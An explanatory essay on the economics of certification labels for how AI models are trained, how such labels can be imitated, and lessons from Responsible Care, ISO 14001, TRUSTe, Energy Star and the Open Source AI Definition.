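# Certification labels for how AI models are trained, and how they resist imitation

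## What a training label claims and how it can be imitated

A certification label is a public sign from a third party that the label's holder meets a stated standard. Fair-trade coffee and energy-efficient appliances carry such labels. In artificial intelligence, some labels concern training, the computation that turns data into a working model. A certifier might vouch that a developer used only data it had a licence for, or that outside experts tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. Buyers, regulators and the public may care about either fact, for reasons ranging from copyright liability to safety. A trusted label earns its holder money, which gives other companies a reason to imitate it.

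### Why a finished model does not reveal its training

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. The file doesn't list the training documents or record who tested the model. Most buyers don't even receive the file. They send questions to the developer's servers and read the answers. This lets them measure how well the model writes code or how often it refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the developer paid for the novels in its training data.

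If a model recites many pages of a novel that its developer claims never to have used, the claim is very doubtful. A model's failure to recite the novel proves little, though, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Outside evidence can therefore sometimes refute a training claim, but it can rarely provide the confirmation that a buyer who wants assurance needs.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to apply the economics of labels to AI, separates credence attributes, which outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost, from Potemkin attributes, which outsiders cannot establish without inside information. Bias in a hiring model is a credence attribute. A rejected applicant cannot detect it from a single decision, but an organisation that collects thousands of decisions can find the pattern.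 How extensively the developer tested the model is a Potemkin attribute, and so, in general, is how a product was made. Claims about training therefore concern Potemkin attributes.

Developers and testers make several kinds of statement about a model, and advertising tends to blur them. A self-declaration is a company's own statement that it meets a standard, with no outside check, such as a sentence in the model's documentation to the effect that the company licensed all its data. A test report is an account of what a tester did with a particular model and what came out. It can be thorough and honest and still leave readers to decide whether the results are good enough, and it usually concerns the model's behaviour, not its history. A certification label involves a published standard, a certifier who compares the applicant with it, and a decision to grant or refuse, which the certifier can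 later reverse. (What Cihon and colleagues call self-certification is a self-declaration in these terms.)

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-declarations earn little trust because nobody verifies them, and that they also punish candour. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses exposes them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and the paper advocates certification, but the mechanism it describes is an old one in economics and does not depend on the survey.

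### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using second-hand cars as its example. Suppose cars vary evenly in quality between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, since the buyer always values it more. But the buyer cannot see quality, so all cars must have the same price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to the buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the buyer values the average car at about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so no car sells.

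Akerlof concluded from this that cheats do harm both by taking deceived customers' money and by driving out honest trade, because customers can no longer trust anyone. He listed institutions that counteract the problem: guarantees, brand names, licensing, and certificates such as diplomas. Brand names work partly because a disappointed customer can retaliate by not buying again.

Customers can retaliate only if they find out they were misled. The owner of a bad car knows within months, but the buyer of a model trained on pirated books may never know, because the model works just as well. A guarantee has the same weakness, since it pays out only when someone can prove the breach. Buyers therefore have to rely more on certification for training claims than for cars, and a certifier who does not inspect the developer's operation knows no more than the buyer.

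### What it takes for a label to be credible

Suppose a certifier grants a label to models trained only on licensed data. A model sells for 100 if buyers believe it is certified and for 40 otherwise, so the label is worth 60. Meeting the standard costs 45, including the audit, which leaves an honest developer with a gain of 15. Faking the label costs 5, and an imitator who gets caught keeps the proceeds of the sale but pays 200 in fines, damages and lost business.

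*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly sign of quality is credible. In its example, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive *y* and the more productive *y*/2. Suppose an employer pays 2 to everyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive will acquire it, so the employer's assumption about who is more productive will prove correct. If it is below 1, the less productive will acquire it too, and if it is above 2, nobody will. In general, a signal is credible when it costs the unqualified more than they gain from it and costs the qualified less than they gain.

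The label example meets half of this condition, because 45 is less than 60, but fails the other half if nobody checks. Faking costs 5, so the unqualified get the label for a ninth of what the qualified pay, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. In his job market, the cost gap exists from the start because he assumes that education costs less for more productive people. With a training label, somebody has to create the gap by inspecting holders and penalising those who hold it falsely.

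If *p* is the chance of being caught, faking costs 5 + 200*p* on average. It is profitable only if that cost is below 60, which requires *p* to be below 27.5%.

| Chance of being caught | Average gain from faking | Gain from honest compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 15 |
| 10% | 35 | 15 |
| 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 27.5% | 0 | 15 |
| 40% | −25 | 15 |

Between 20% and 27.5%, the checks begin to deter companies that were already close to meeting the standard from faking the label, but they don't deter the worst offenders. A company that can comply for 45 now does better by complying, but faking is still the better choice for one that would have to spend more than 60, perhaps because it has already trained on scraped books and would have to start again.

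The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. Suppose the certifier can only withdraw the label, so a caught imitator loses just the 60 it would have earned from it. Faking is then profitable unless the certifier catches nearly 92% of imitators. If the certifier can instead set any penalty, but training is so well hidden that it catches only 5% of imitators, the penalty would have to exceed 1,100 to deter faking, more than eighteen times the value of the label. To protect a label for a hidden process, a certifier needs either an unusually good view of that process or very heavy penalties, and a voluntary scheme may have neither.

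Suppose 30% of label holders are false, and buyers know the share but not the names. A labelled model is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 to a buyer, and the premium over an unlabelled model falls from 60 to 42. This is less than the 45 that compliance costs, so honest holders leave. They would leave at any false share above 25%, where the premium is exactly 45. Where checks are rare, imitators stay, because 42 is still far more than their cost of 5. Each honest departure raises the share of false holders and lowers the premium further, as in Akerlof's car market. If buyers instead take the label at face value, honest holders lose nothing and buyers bear the whole loss, paying 100 for models worth 40 to them.

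### The label as a club good

Label holders share the premium, which makes it what economists call a club good, a benefit that is available to all members and from which non-members can be excluded. The theory goes back to Buchanan (1965), who wrote *An Economic Theory of Clubs* with swimming pools and golf courses in mind. Adding members lowers each member's dues but at some point makes the pool more crowded. The club is the best size for its members when the gain from admitting one more person just equals the harm from extra crowding.

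Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, where the members share a good name instead of a pool. One factory's use of the name leaves no less of it for the others. Crowding is still possible because, as they note, membership does little to distinguish a firm if every firm belongs. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, a study of sellers on eBay's British marketplace, likewise found that the site's "top rated seller" badge raised demand more in categories with few other badge holders. The badge also had a larger effect in more competitive markets and for sellers with shorter track records. If buyers of AI behave similarly, a training label would do more for an unknown start-up than for a famous laboratory. The parallel is loose, however, because eBay runs the marketplace and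 can observe its sellers' trades, while no certifier has a comparable view of a training run.

Every club of this sort has to attract members while upholding its standards, and Coglianese and Nash start from this tension in *Government Clubs*. In the invented example, if a stricter audit adds more than 15 to the cost of compliance, honest companies have no reason to apply. If the certifier relaxes the standard to attract more of them, buyers who notice will stop paying 100.

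Someone has to keep imitators from exploiting a label's reputation, and individual label holders have little reason to do so. Suppose one of ten holders uses the label falsely. Once buyers know that one label in ten is false, the premium drops from 60 to 54, so each of the nine honest holders loses 6 and together they lose 54. A lawsuit that cost 40 would be worthwhile if the nine shared the expense, but not if one of them had to pay for it alone. Unless a certifier or a public authority takes on the work, the imitator may well go unchallenged even though all the holders know who it is.

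Cihon and colleagues drew their advice for AI labels from management research on older industries. Certifiers should assess holders continuously, not once, and should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Failing should be expensive, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that good applicants stay away. In the example, continuous assessment and independent evidence raise the chance of catching an imitator, making failure expensive raises the 200, and limiting the burden holds down the 45. Independent evidence is the hardest of these to achieve for AI. In 2021 Cihon and colleagues judged documentation of training data and model characteristics to be perhaps the most mature available way to check claims, and developers mostly write that documentation themselves.

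They also reviewed seven programmes and proposals of the time, among them a Maltese government scheme that had yet to receive an application. None certified process management in its own right, although Malta's reviewers were to look at development processes when certifying a system. The authors rated self-certification as highly feasible but poor at matching the symbol to the facts. For third-party certification of AI systems, the paper rates the same match "medium" in the text and "high" in the table. With so few programmes in operation, the authors had little but their own judgment to base these ratings on.

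### Five forms of imitation

Imitation means benefiting from a label's reputation without meeting its standard. Outright fraud is one way to do this, but probably not the most attractive.

The crudest form of imitation is forgery, in which a company puts the label on a model that no certifier has examined. The figures of 5 and 200 fit this case best. Forgery is also the easiest form to expose, because the certifier can publish a list of label holders for any buyer to consult, but it thrives where buyers don't check the list.

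A more careful company doesn't copy the sign but makes the same claim in similar words. It advertises "responsibly sourced training data" and lets buyers associate the phrase with the label. There is no certificate to withdraw, and trademark law can protect a distinctive sign but gives much weaker protection to ordinary descriptive words. This kind of imitation can be more profitable than compliance, even if it only partly persuades buyers. If the phrase earns 30, half the label's premium, and costs 5 with no real prospect of a penalty, the company gains 25, compared with 15 for the honest label holder.

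A company can also imitate a strict label by getting a similar-looking one from a lax certifier. The certificate is genuine and the company describes it truthfully, but the standard behind it is weaker. For instance, it may allow any data that the developer found on a public website. If this certificate costs 10 and buyers cannot tell the two labels apart, the company gains 50. The company has broken none of the strict certifier's rules, so that certifier cannot punish it. Certifiers paid by the companies they certify have some reason to compete by weakening their standards.

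A developer that lowers its standards after certification is harder to spot from outside, because it deserved the label at the start. For example, a developer could clear its data licences for a January audit, receive a one-year label, and start training on unlicensed text in March. An audit held only at entry would not catch this. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, call this behaviour shirking and list outside audits, compulsory disclosure of audit findings, and sanctions as possible remedies.

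The last form, stretching a certificate to a model it did not cover, is easy in AI because developers release new versions often, and two versions may share a name. A certificate for one version can stay on the developer's website after a new version, trained on different data, replaces it. A company can also display a certificate for its management procedures beside a product, leading customers to think the product is certified. Unlike a company that slackens, which breaks the terms of a certificate that does apply to it, a company that stretches a certificate may be keeping all its terms while using it to promote something it doesn't cover. Customers who use a model only through the developer's servers can't easily notice this, because they have no file to compare with the one the certifier examined.

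### Four questions for any label

A training label may certify a dataset, a training run, a finished model, a set of company procedures or the company itself. What it certifies determines how much more someone can make it appear to cover, and also affects whether the label is worth having. Cihon and colleagues warn that a certificate can be accurate and still miss its purpose. For example, a developer could license every text from publishers who never consulted the writers. A label for licensed data would then be true but of no use to a buyer who wanted writers to have a say.

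Who checks the label, and with what access, largely determines *p*. An assessor who reads only the developer's own summary will catch careless imitators, but catching a determined one takes evidence from the training run itself or from an insider.

A certifier can refuse an applicant, but it may not be able to stop a non-member from using the sign, a similar phrase or a look-alike label. That depends on who owns the sign and the words, and on whether buyers can tell a strict standard from a weak one.

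An imitator may face no consequence, quiet removal from a list, public decertification, a damages claim or a fine. In the invented example, removal from the list deters imitators only if the certifier catches more than nine in ten of them, while a penalty of 200 is enough if it catches a little over one in four.

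## Three older labels: Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and TRUSTe

The licensed-data example used invented prices and penalties. To see whether a real label attracts companies that fall short of its standard, researchers need a record of the companies' conduct that doesn't come from the certifier. Such records are rare, but American chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, and regulators log breaches of air-pollution rules. In the 2000s, the company SiteAdvisor used automated programs to visit hundreds of thousands of websites and check which ones sent junk mail or offered harmful software. Researchers could use these records to compare label holders with companies without the label.

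### Responsible Care, a badge without sanctions

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the classic test of a programme without outside checks. It covers Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who has surveyed such codes, notes that trade associations began to police their members' environmental conduct only in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

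The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how companies organised their work but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive.

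No outsider had to check these grades. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In this form Responsible Care was hardly a certification label, because the badge its members shared was based on their own declarations.

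Some scholars expected the badge to work anyway, because chief executives might shame a laggard in a closed meeting, engineers might trade methods for cutting waste, and companies might start to see pollution as their own problem. Others expected opportunism. Dirty companies would join to hide among clean ones, or members would make less effort once the badge had reduced the pressure on them.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the government's Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did by 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities. Because the inventory includes both chlorine gas and food colouring, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They took the weights from the official thresholds at which an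 accidental spill calls for emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated, for each branch of the industry and each year, how much a plant of a given size would be expected to emit:

*E\** = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

Here *s* is the plant's size, measured by number of employees. A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual emissions and *E\**, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than expected for its size and line of business. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

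Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. The tendency was statistically significant but small, with a correlation of only about 0.08 between membership and a company's score. An innocent explanation is that dirty companies have the most to learn from their peers. Whether members then cleaned up faster matters more.

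From 1990 to 1996, the scores of Responsible Care members improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies that their data might have missed. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many. The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, as King and Lenox acknowledge, but they found no sign in any version of the analysis that it made members improve faster.

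The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and by less than two among members. A chart of the industry's total emissions would have hidden this difference and made the programme look very successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and officials to companies that hadn't joined.

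These findings call for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or needed fewer workers for the same output, and either would make them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models explain only about 5% to 7% of the variation in yearly improvement. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have done better on, say, worker safety or emergency planning.

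King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. Membership made companies look alike, which hid the worst of them, and after an accident a member could cite the codes as proof that it had taken care. This works as long as outsiders can't see how members perform. The association was also protecting a reputation, which a trade association can try to improve by changing public opinion without reducing pollution, whereas a fishing village that tolerates overfishing runs out of fish.

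For contrast, King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to police one another. It twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sanctions. Based on it, King and Lenox hypothesise that industry programmes need penalties from "informed outsiders".

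King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care, or that dirty ones were rushing in after 1990. The economics of labels had predicted that honest holders would leave once enough false ones had diluted the premium, as they did in the licensed-data example. Perhaps the clean companies had too much to lose, since leaving the program also meant leaving the trade association.

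The association did change the programme, and members could no longer rely on grading themselves. When Lenox presented follow-up research, his university's student newspaper carried the industry's reply in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). The association had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's evolution remarkable, citing its mandatory compliance and auditing.

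The association removed the fault that King and Lenox had diagnosed, but the evidence that this solved the problem is much weaker than the evidence that the problem existed. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The report is evidence that their criticism changed the rules, but not that the new rules reduced pollution. King and Lenox's own data end in 1996, too early to show whether they did.

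### ISO 14001 and the value of an audit

ISO 14001 is a useful comparison because its requirements resemble those of Responsible Care. It is a standard for environmental management systems, the procedures a company uses to track its effects on the environment and correct mistakes. The International Organization for Standardization, a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies, published it in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to fix problems. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so even a plant with a terrible environmental record can be certified.

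The important difference is the use of outside auditors. A company may itself declare that it meets ISO 14001, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor, and certified facilities are audited again every year. Around 2000, setting up the system and passing the initial audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

Potoski and Prakash, who brought club theory to such programmes, also tested whether ISO 14001 changed its members' behaviour. They collected data on 3,709 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed a facility as breaking clean-air rules. This measures compliance rather than pollution, because many of the rules concern equipment and paperwork.

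Comparing certified and uncertified plants directly could mislead. Well-run plants might seek the certificate because it costs them little, which would make it look effective even if it changed nothing. Plants in trouble might seek it to placate regulators, which would make it look useless. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, its past inspections, breaches and emissions, its neighbourhood and its state's laws. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, holding past compliance and other factors constant and adding a correction from the first step. The correction is meant to account for traits missing from the data, such as a conscientious manager, that could affect both a facility's decision to join and its later record.

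To separate the two effects, they relied partly on a factor they assumed influenced joining but had no direct influence on compliance. They chose past emissions because American clean-air rules mostly prescribe control technology and record-keeping, not the amount a plant may emit. The assumption may be wrong, since a sloppy plant may well both emit more and neglect its paperwork, but they report that the results don't depend on the choice of factor.

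Facilities with mixed compliance records were more likely to join than those with the best or worst records. A facility that had obeyed the rules throughout 1995 and 1996 had an estimated 1% chance of joining, as did one that had broken them throughout. The chance was nearly twice as high for a facility that had been in breach about half the time. Facilities in the middle had something to gain from a better reputation and could plausibly earn it.

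In the main model, certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach by 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash round to about 7%, or 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 point to 14. They also write that certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only 1.1 points, or four days a year. They do not reconcile the two results. If the smaller gap is a plain comparison of the groups, most of the estimated benefit comes from the correction for self-selection, which implies that certified facilities would have done worse without certification than their measured traits suggested. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

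In *Covenants with weak swords*, also from 2005, Potoski and Prakash studied emissions from more than 3,000 facilities. Those with the certificate reduced their pollution more than those without it, even after statistical controls. Their later book reports the same effect on average, but they add that the certificate's reputation is worth more in some countries and industries than in others. Other studies have had mixed results.

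The title of the 2005 paper plays on Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words. Potoski and Prakash use it to separate two jobs that any label has to do, and a label can fail at either. Entry standards set out what members must do, which determines what the label means and how much it costs to join. The "sword" is whatever holds members to those commitments afterwards, chiefly audits and sanctions.

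ISO 14001 has weak enforcement, with annual audits but apparently no way to punish a member that fails to meet the standard. Early Responsible Care had no audits, and Potoski and Prakash think this explains the different results. They suggest that the management system prevents breaches caused by ignorance, because somebody at the plant has to find out what the rules are, and that the outside auditor deters deliberate breaches. Plant managers and regulators repeatedly made the point about auditors in interviews. An audit also carries some threat because it can uncover violations that regulators may then penalise.

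This explanation is plausible, but Potoski and Prakash call it a conjecture, and they have no direct evidence for the mechanism. The studies of the two programmes cover different years and industries. Responsible Care enrolled whole companies as part of their trade-association membership, while ISO 14001 certified individual sites that had asked for it. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

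### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display on their registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, favoured such private seals over detailed regulation of online privacy. To qualify, a site had to publish a privacy policy, disclose how it used personal data, accept a complaints procedure and pay up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

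Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, argued that TRUSTe's certification was far too easy to get. TRUSTe mostly relied on what applicants said about themselves. It received 3,416 user complaints from January 2003 onwards, and by its own account none of them led it to require changes from a member or carry out an on-site audit. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

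To find out what the sites did, Edelman used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he discloses he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware, software that monitors users without their knowledge. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, for about half a million of the most popular sites.

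| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argues that a seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his counts, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

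Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, to address the objection that these sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and that their operators are also more likely to want a privacy seal. The negative association remained but was weaker.

The apparently encouraging result for BBBOnLine rests on three bad sites out of 287 and isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate turns negative, but that isn't significant either. BBBOnLine did check more, requiring membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a satisfactory record of handling complaints and compliance with some three dozen rules on privacy policies and practices. The data are consistent with these checks having kept bad sites out, but don't establish that they did.

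Edelman also looked at TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of the 61 sites on the July 1998 list was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The last figure is below the 5.4% in the table because it covers the whole list, not just popular sites. Since he had no old ratings, he had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did later. Subject to that assumption, the pattern fits his explanation of how a poor seal can survive. Respectable early members give the seal a good name, and newer, worse members profit from it because users are slow to notice the difference.

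TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something before certification. It also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named had left the programme, and that a third had never been certified but appeared on its customer list because of a database error. The fourth was still in the programme, and TRUSTe was going to require it to submit its software for a separate certificate.

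TRUSTe's main objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. This is partly fair, because a site can send a user hundreds of messages a week and still follow a privacy policy that says it will, and at the time the seal didn't cover downloadable software. Edelman replies that users don't know such details and take a seal as a general sign of decent conduct. On that view, many of the bad sites were taking advantage of users' trust in the seal without breaking its terms. The dispute is therefore more about what a seal should mean than about how the sites behaved.

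Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe added under the company's blog post that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out, so an outsider with his own data had done part of the certifier's work.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over charges that the company had skipped annual rechecks of its seal holders more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that every holder was rechecked every year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe's chief executive said that it had carried out the reviews in most cases.

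The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) made the settlement final. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review. For ten years it also had to give the FTC sworn details of how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme. Until at least 2035 it may not misrepresent how, or how often, it checks seal holders. Breaching the order could bring a civil penalty, which at the time was up to $16,000 per violation.

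The order required TRUSTe to tell the truth about its checks, but it didn't require the company to recheck every holder each year. Consumer-protection law applied to TRUSTe because it had made a specific factual claim about its own work. A certifier that had promised less would have been harder to charge.

### When the applicant pays the certifier

TRUSTe's income came from the sites it approved. Edelman (2006) wrote in a note accompanying the first version of his study that a certifier that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection is unlikely to enforce tough rules. A certifier also has reason to be lenient because inspections cost money and customers may leave for a less strict competitor.

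A bad certificate mostly harms deceived customers and honest certificate holders, and the certifier suffers only if someone exposes the mistake. Suppose a certifier charges 5,000 a year and would lose 100,000 in other fees if a scandal broke. It would then profit, on average, from admitting a doubtful applicant for a year whenever the chance of exposure was below 5%. It would have reason to refuse only if exposure were more likely or if it cared about more than next year's revenue.

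Reputation ought to limit the temptation, since a seal that everyone distrusts is worth nothing to applicants, but the history of TRUSTe suggests that this can take many years. BBBOnLine was more careful but did not win the market. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the programme to newcomers. If Edelman is right about why its members were better, the work of checking them properly also kept their number small.

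Legal liability could work faster. Edelman proposes holding certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they failed to take reasonable care. TRUSTe's own terms told users not to rely on its certifications. Edelman also suggests that regulators collect and publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. King and Lenox's call for informed outsiders has much the same purpose, since a certifier is less free to be lax when others can see how its customers behave.

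A label can still work when applicants pay for it. Facilities that seek ISO 14001 certification bear the cost of their audits, and Potoski and Prakash still found better compliance among them. Removing the fee doesn't guarantee careful checks either. Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, was run by two federal agencies that didn't depend on applicants for their income. For *Energy Star Program*, the US Government Accountability Office (2010) invented four companies and submitted 20 made-up products. It obtained certification for 15, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster attached. The programme rejected two and never answered about the other three. Real companies contacted two of the fictitious firms hoping to buy from them, because their names were on the official list of partners. From 2011,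 manufacturers had to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and approved by an outside certifier before using the label. Manufacturers pay for this themselves, which introduced a conflict of interest that the old system had avoided. To limit this conflict, the government decides which certifiers it recognises, and those certifiers must retest a sample of products already on the market.

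## "Open source AI": a training label that nobody owns

Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and TRUSTe each had an owner that could, at least on paper, take the label away. Nobody owns the term "open source", which AI developers use often. In software, it means that a licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on a program, and that the program comes with its human-readable source code. In AI, the term also concerns training, because the weights alone don't show what went into a model.

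### The trademark application that lapsed

The people who popularised the term "open source" wanted it to have an owner. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, grew out of a 1998 campaign to promote free software to businesses. According to the launch announcement in *OSI Launch* (2007), the campaigner Bruce Perens applied to register the phrase as a certification mark, which would have fixed its meaning in law. A certification mark is a registered trademark whose owner licenses it to others who meet a published standard.

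The application soon led to an ownership dispute. Perens had filed it while at another non-profit, Software in the Public Interest, and had paid the fee himself, as Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative Gives Up on Trademark* reported. He took it with him to OSI, but his old organisation maintained that it still owned the mark. In June 1999 OSI let the application lapse. OSI's president, Eric Raymond, said in a statement reprinted in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007) that there was "virtually no chance" of registration because the phrase was too descriptive, and that the campaign was partly a victim of its own success.

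Section 2(e)(1) of the Lanham Act, the American trademark statute, bars registration of a mark that merely describes the goods. Otherwise, a baker who owned "fresh bread" could stop other bakers from describing their loaves. Under section 2(f), descriptive words become registrable once the public associates them with a single source, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) may accept five years of substantially exclusive use as evidence. "Open source" became less exclusive with every programmer who adopted the phrase. The statute makes an exception for place names that certify regional origin, which is why Roquefort cheese has an American certification mark, but not for words that describe how a product was made. Under section 33(b)(4), even the owner of a registered descriptive mark can't stop others from using the words fairly and in good faith to describe their own goods.

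OSI instead adopted a longer mark, "OSI Certified", which software companies could use once OSI had approved their licence. By August 2000 its lawyer, Rosen (2000, *Open Source Trademark Application*), was claiming "OSI Certified Open Source Software" as an unregistered certification mark, had applied to register it, and was preparing to oppose somebody else's application for "Open Source" alone. The lawyer Mitchell (2020) found in *Open Source Property* that, on the public record, OSI owns the words only as part of longer marks. In its 1999 statement, OSI relied on market pressure to protect the bare phrase and told buyers who saw no OSI mark to read the licence themselves.

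That advice was practical for software. A licence is a public text, so a sceptical customer can compare it with OSI's list in a few minutes and easily expose a false claim. A court may also punish a false claim, regardless of who owns the term. The database company Neo4j had added a restriction on commercial use to the open-source licence for one of its products. A rival removed the restriction and advertised its own version as free and open source. In *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld an order against this advertising as false. But the decision depended on whether the rival had the right to remove the restriction, so it did not settle how broadly the term "open source" can be used. OSI's critics still bring up the failed trademark. *OSI Really Did Initiate Open Source* responds to a critic who took that failure as a sign that OSI had tried to take control of a phrase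 already in wide use.

### A description in place of the data

The board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 participants from 27 countries. The definition says that anyone may use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and may also study, modify and share it. The developer must release everything a person would need to modify the system properly, including the weights and all the code used to filter the data and to train and run the system.

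The requirement for the data itself is weaker. The developer must provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This must cover all the training data, including any the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it. The same conditions apply to anything called "open source weights", so a developer can't avoid them by calling only the weights open source.

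Many free-software advocates objected at once. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, also saw the definition as a break with what most advocates believe. If ordinary open-source software inserted advertisements into its output, a user could delete the lines responsible and recompile the program. If a model with secret training data did the same, the user could train it to behave differently but couldn't look for the documents that caused the behavior.

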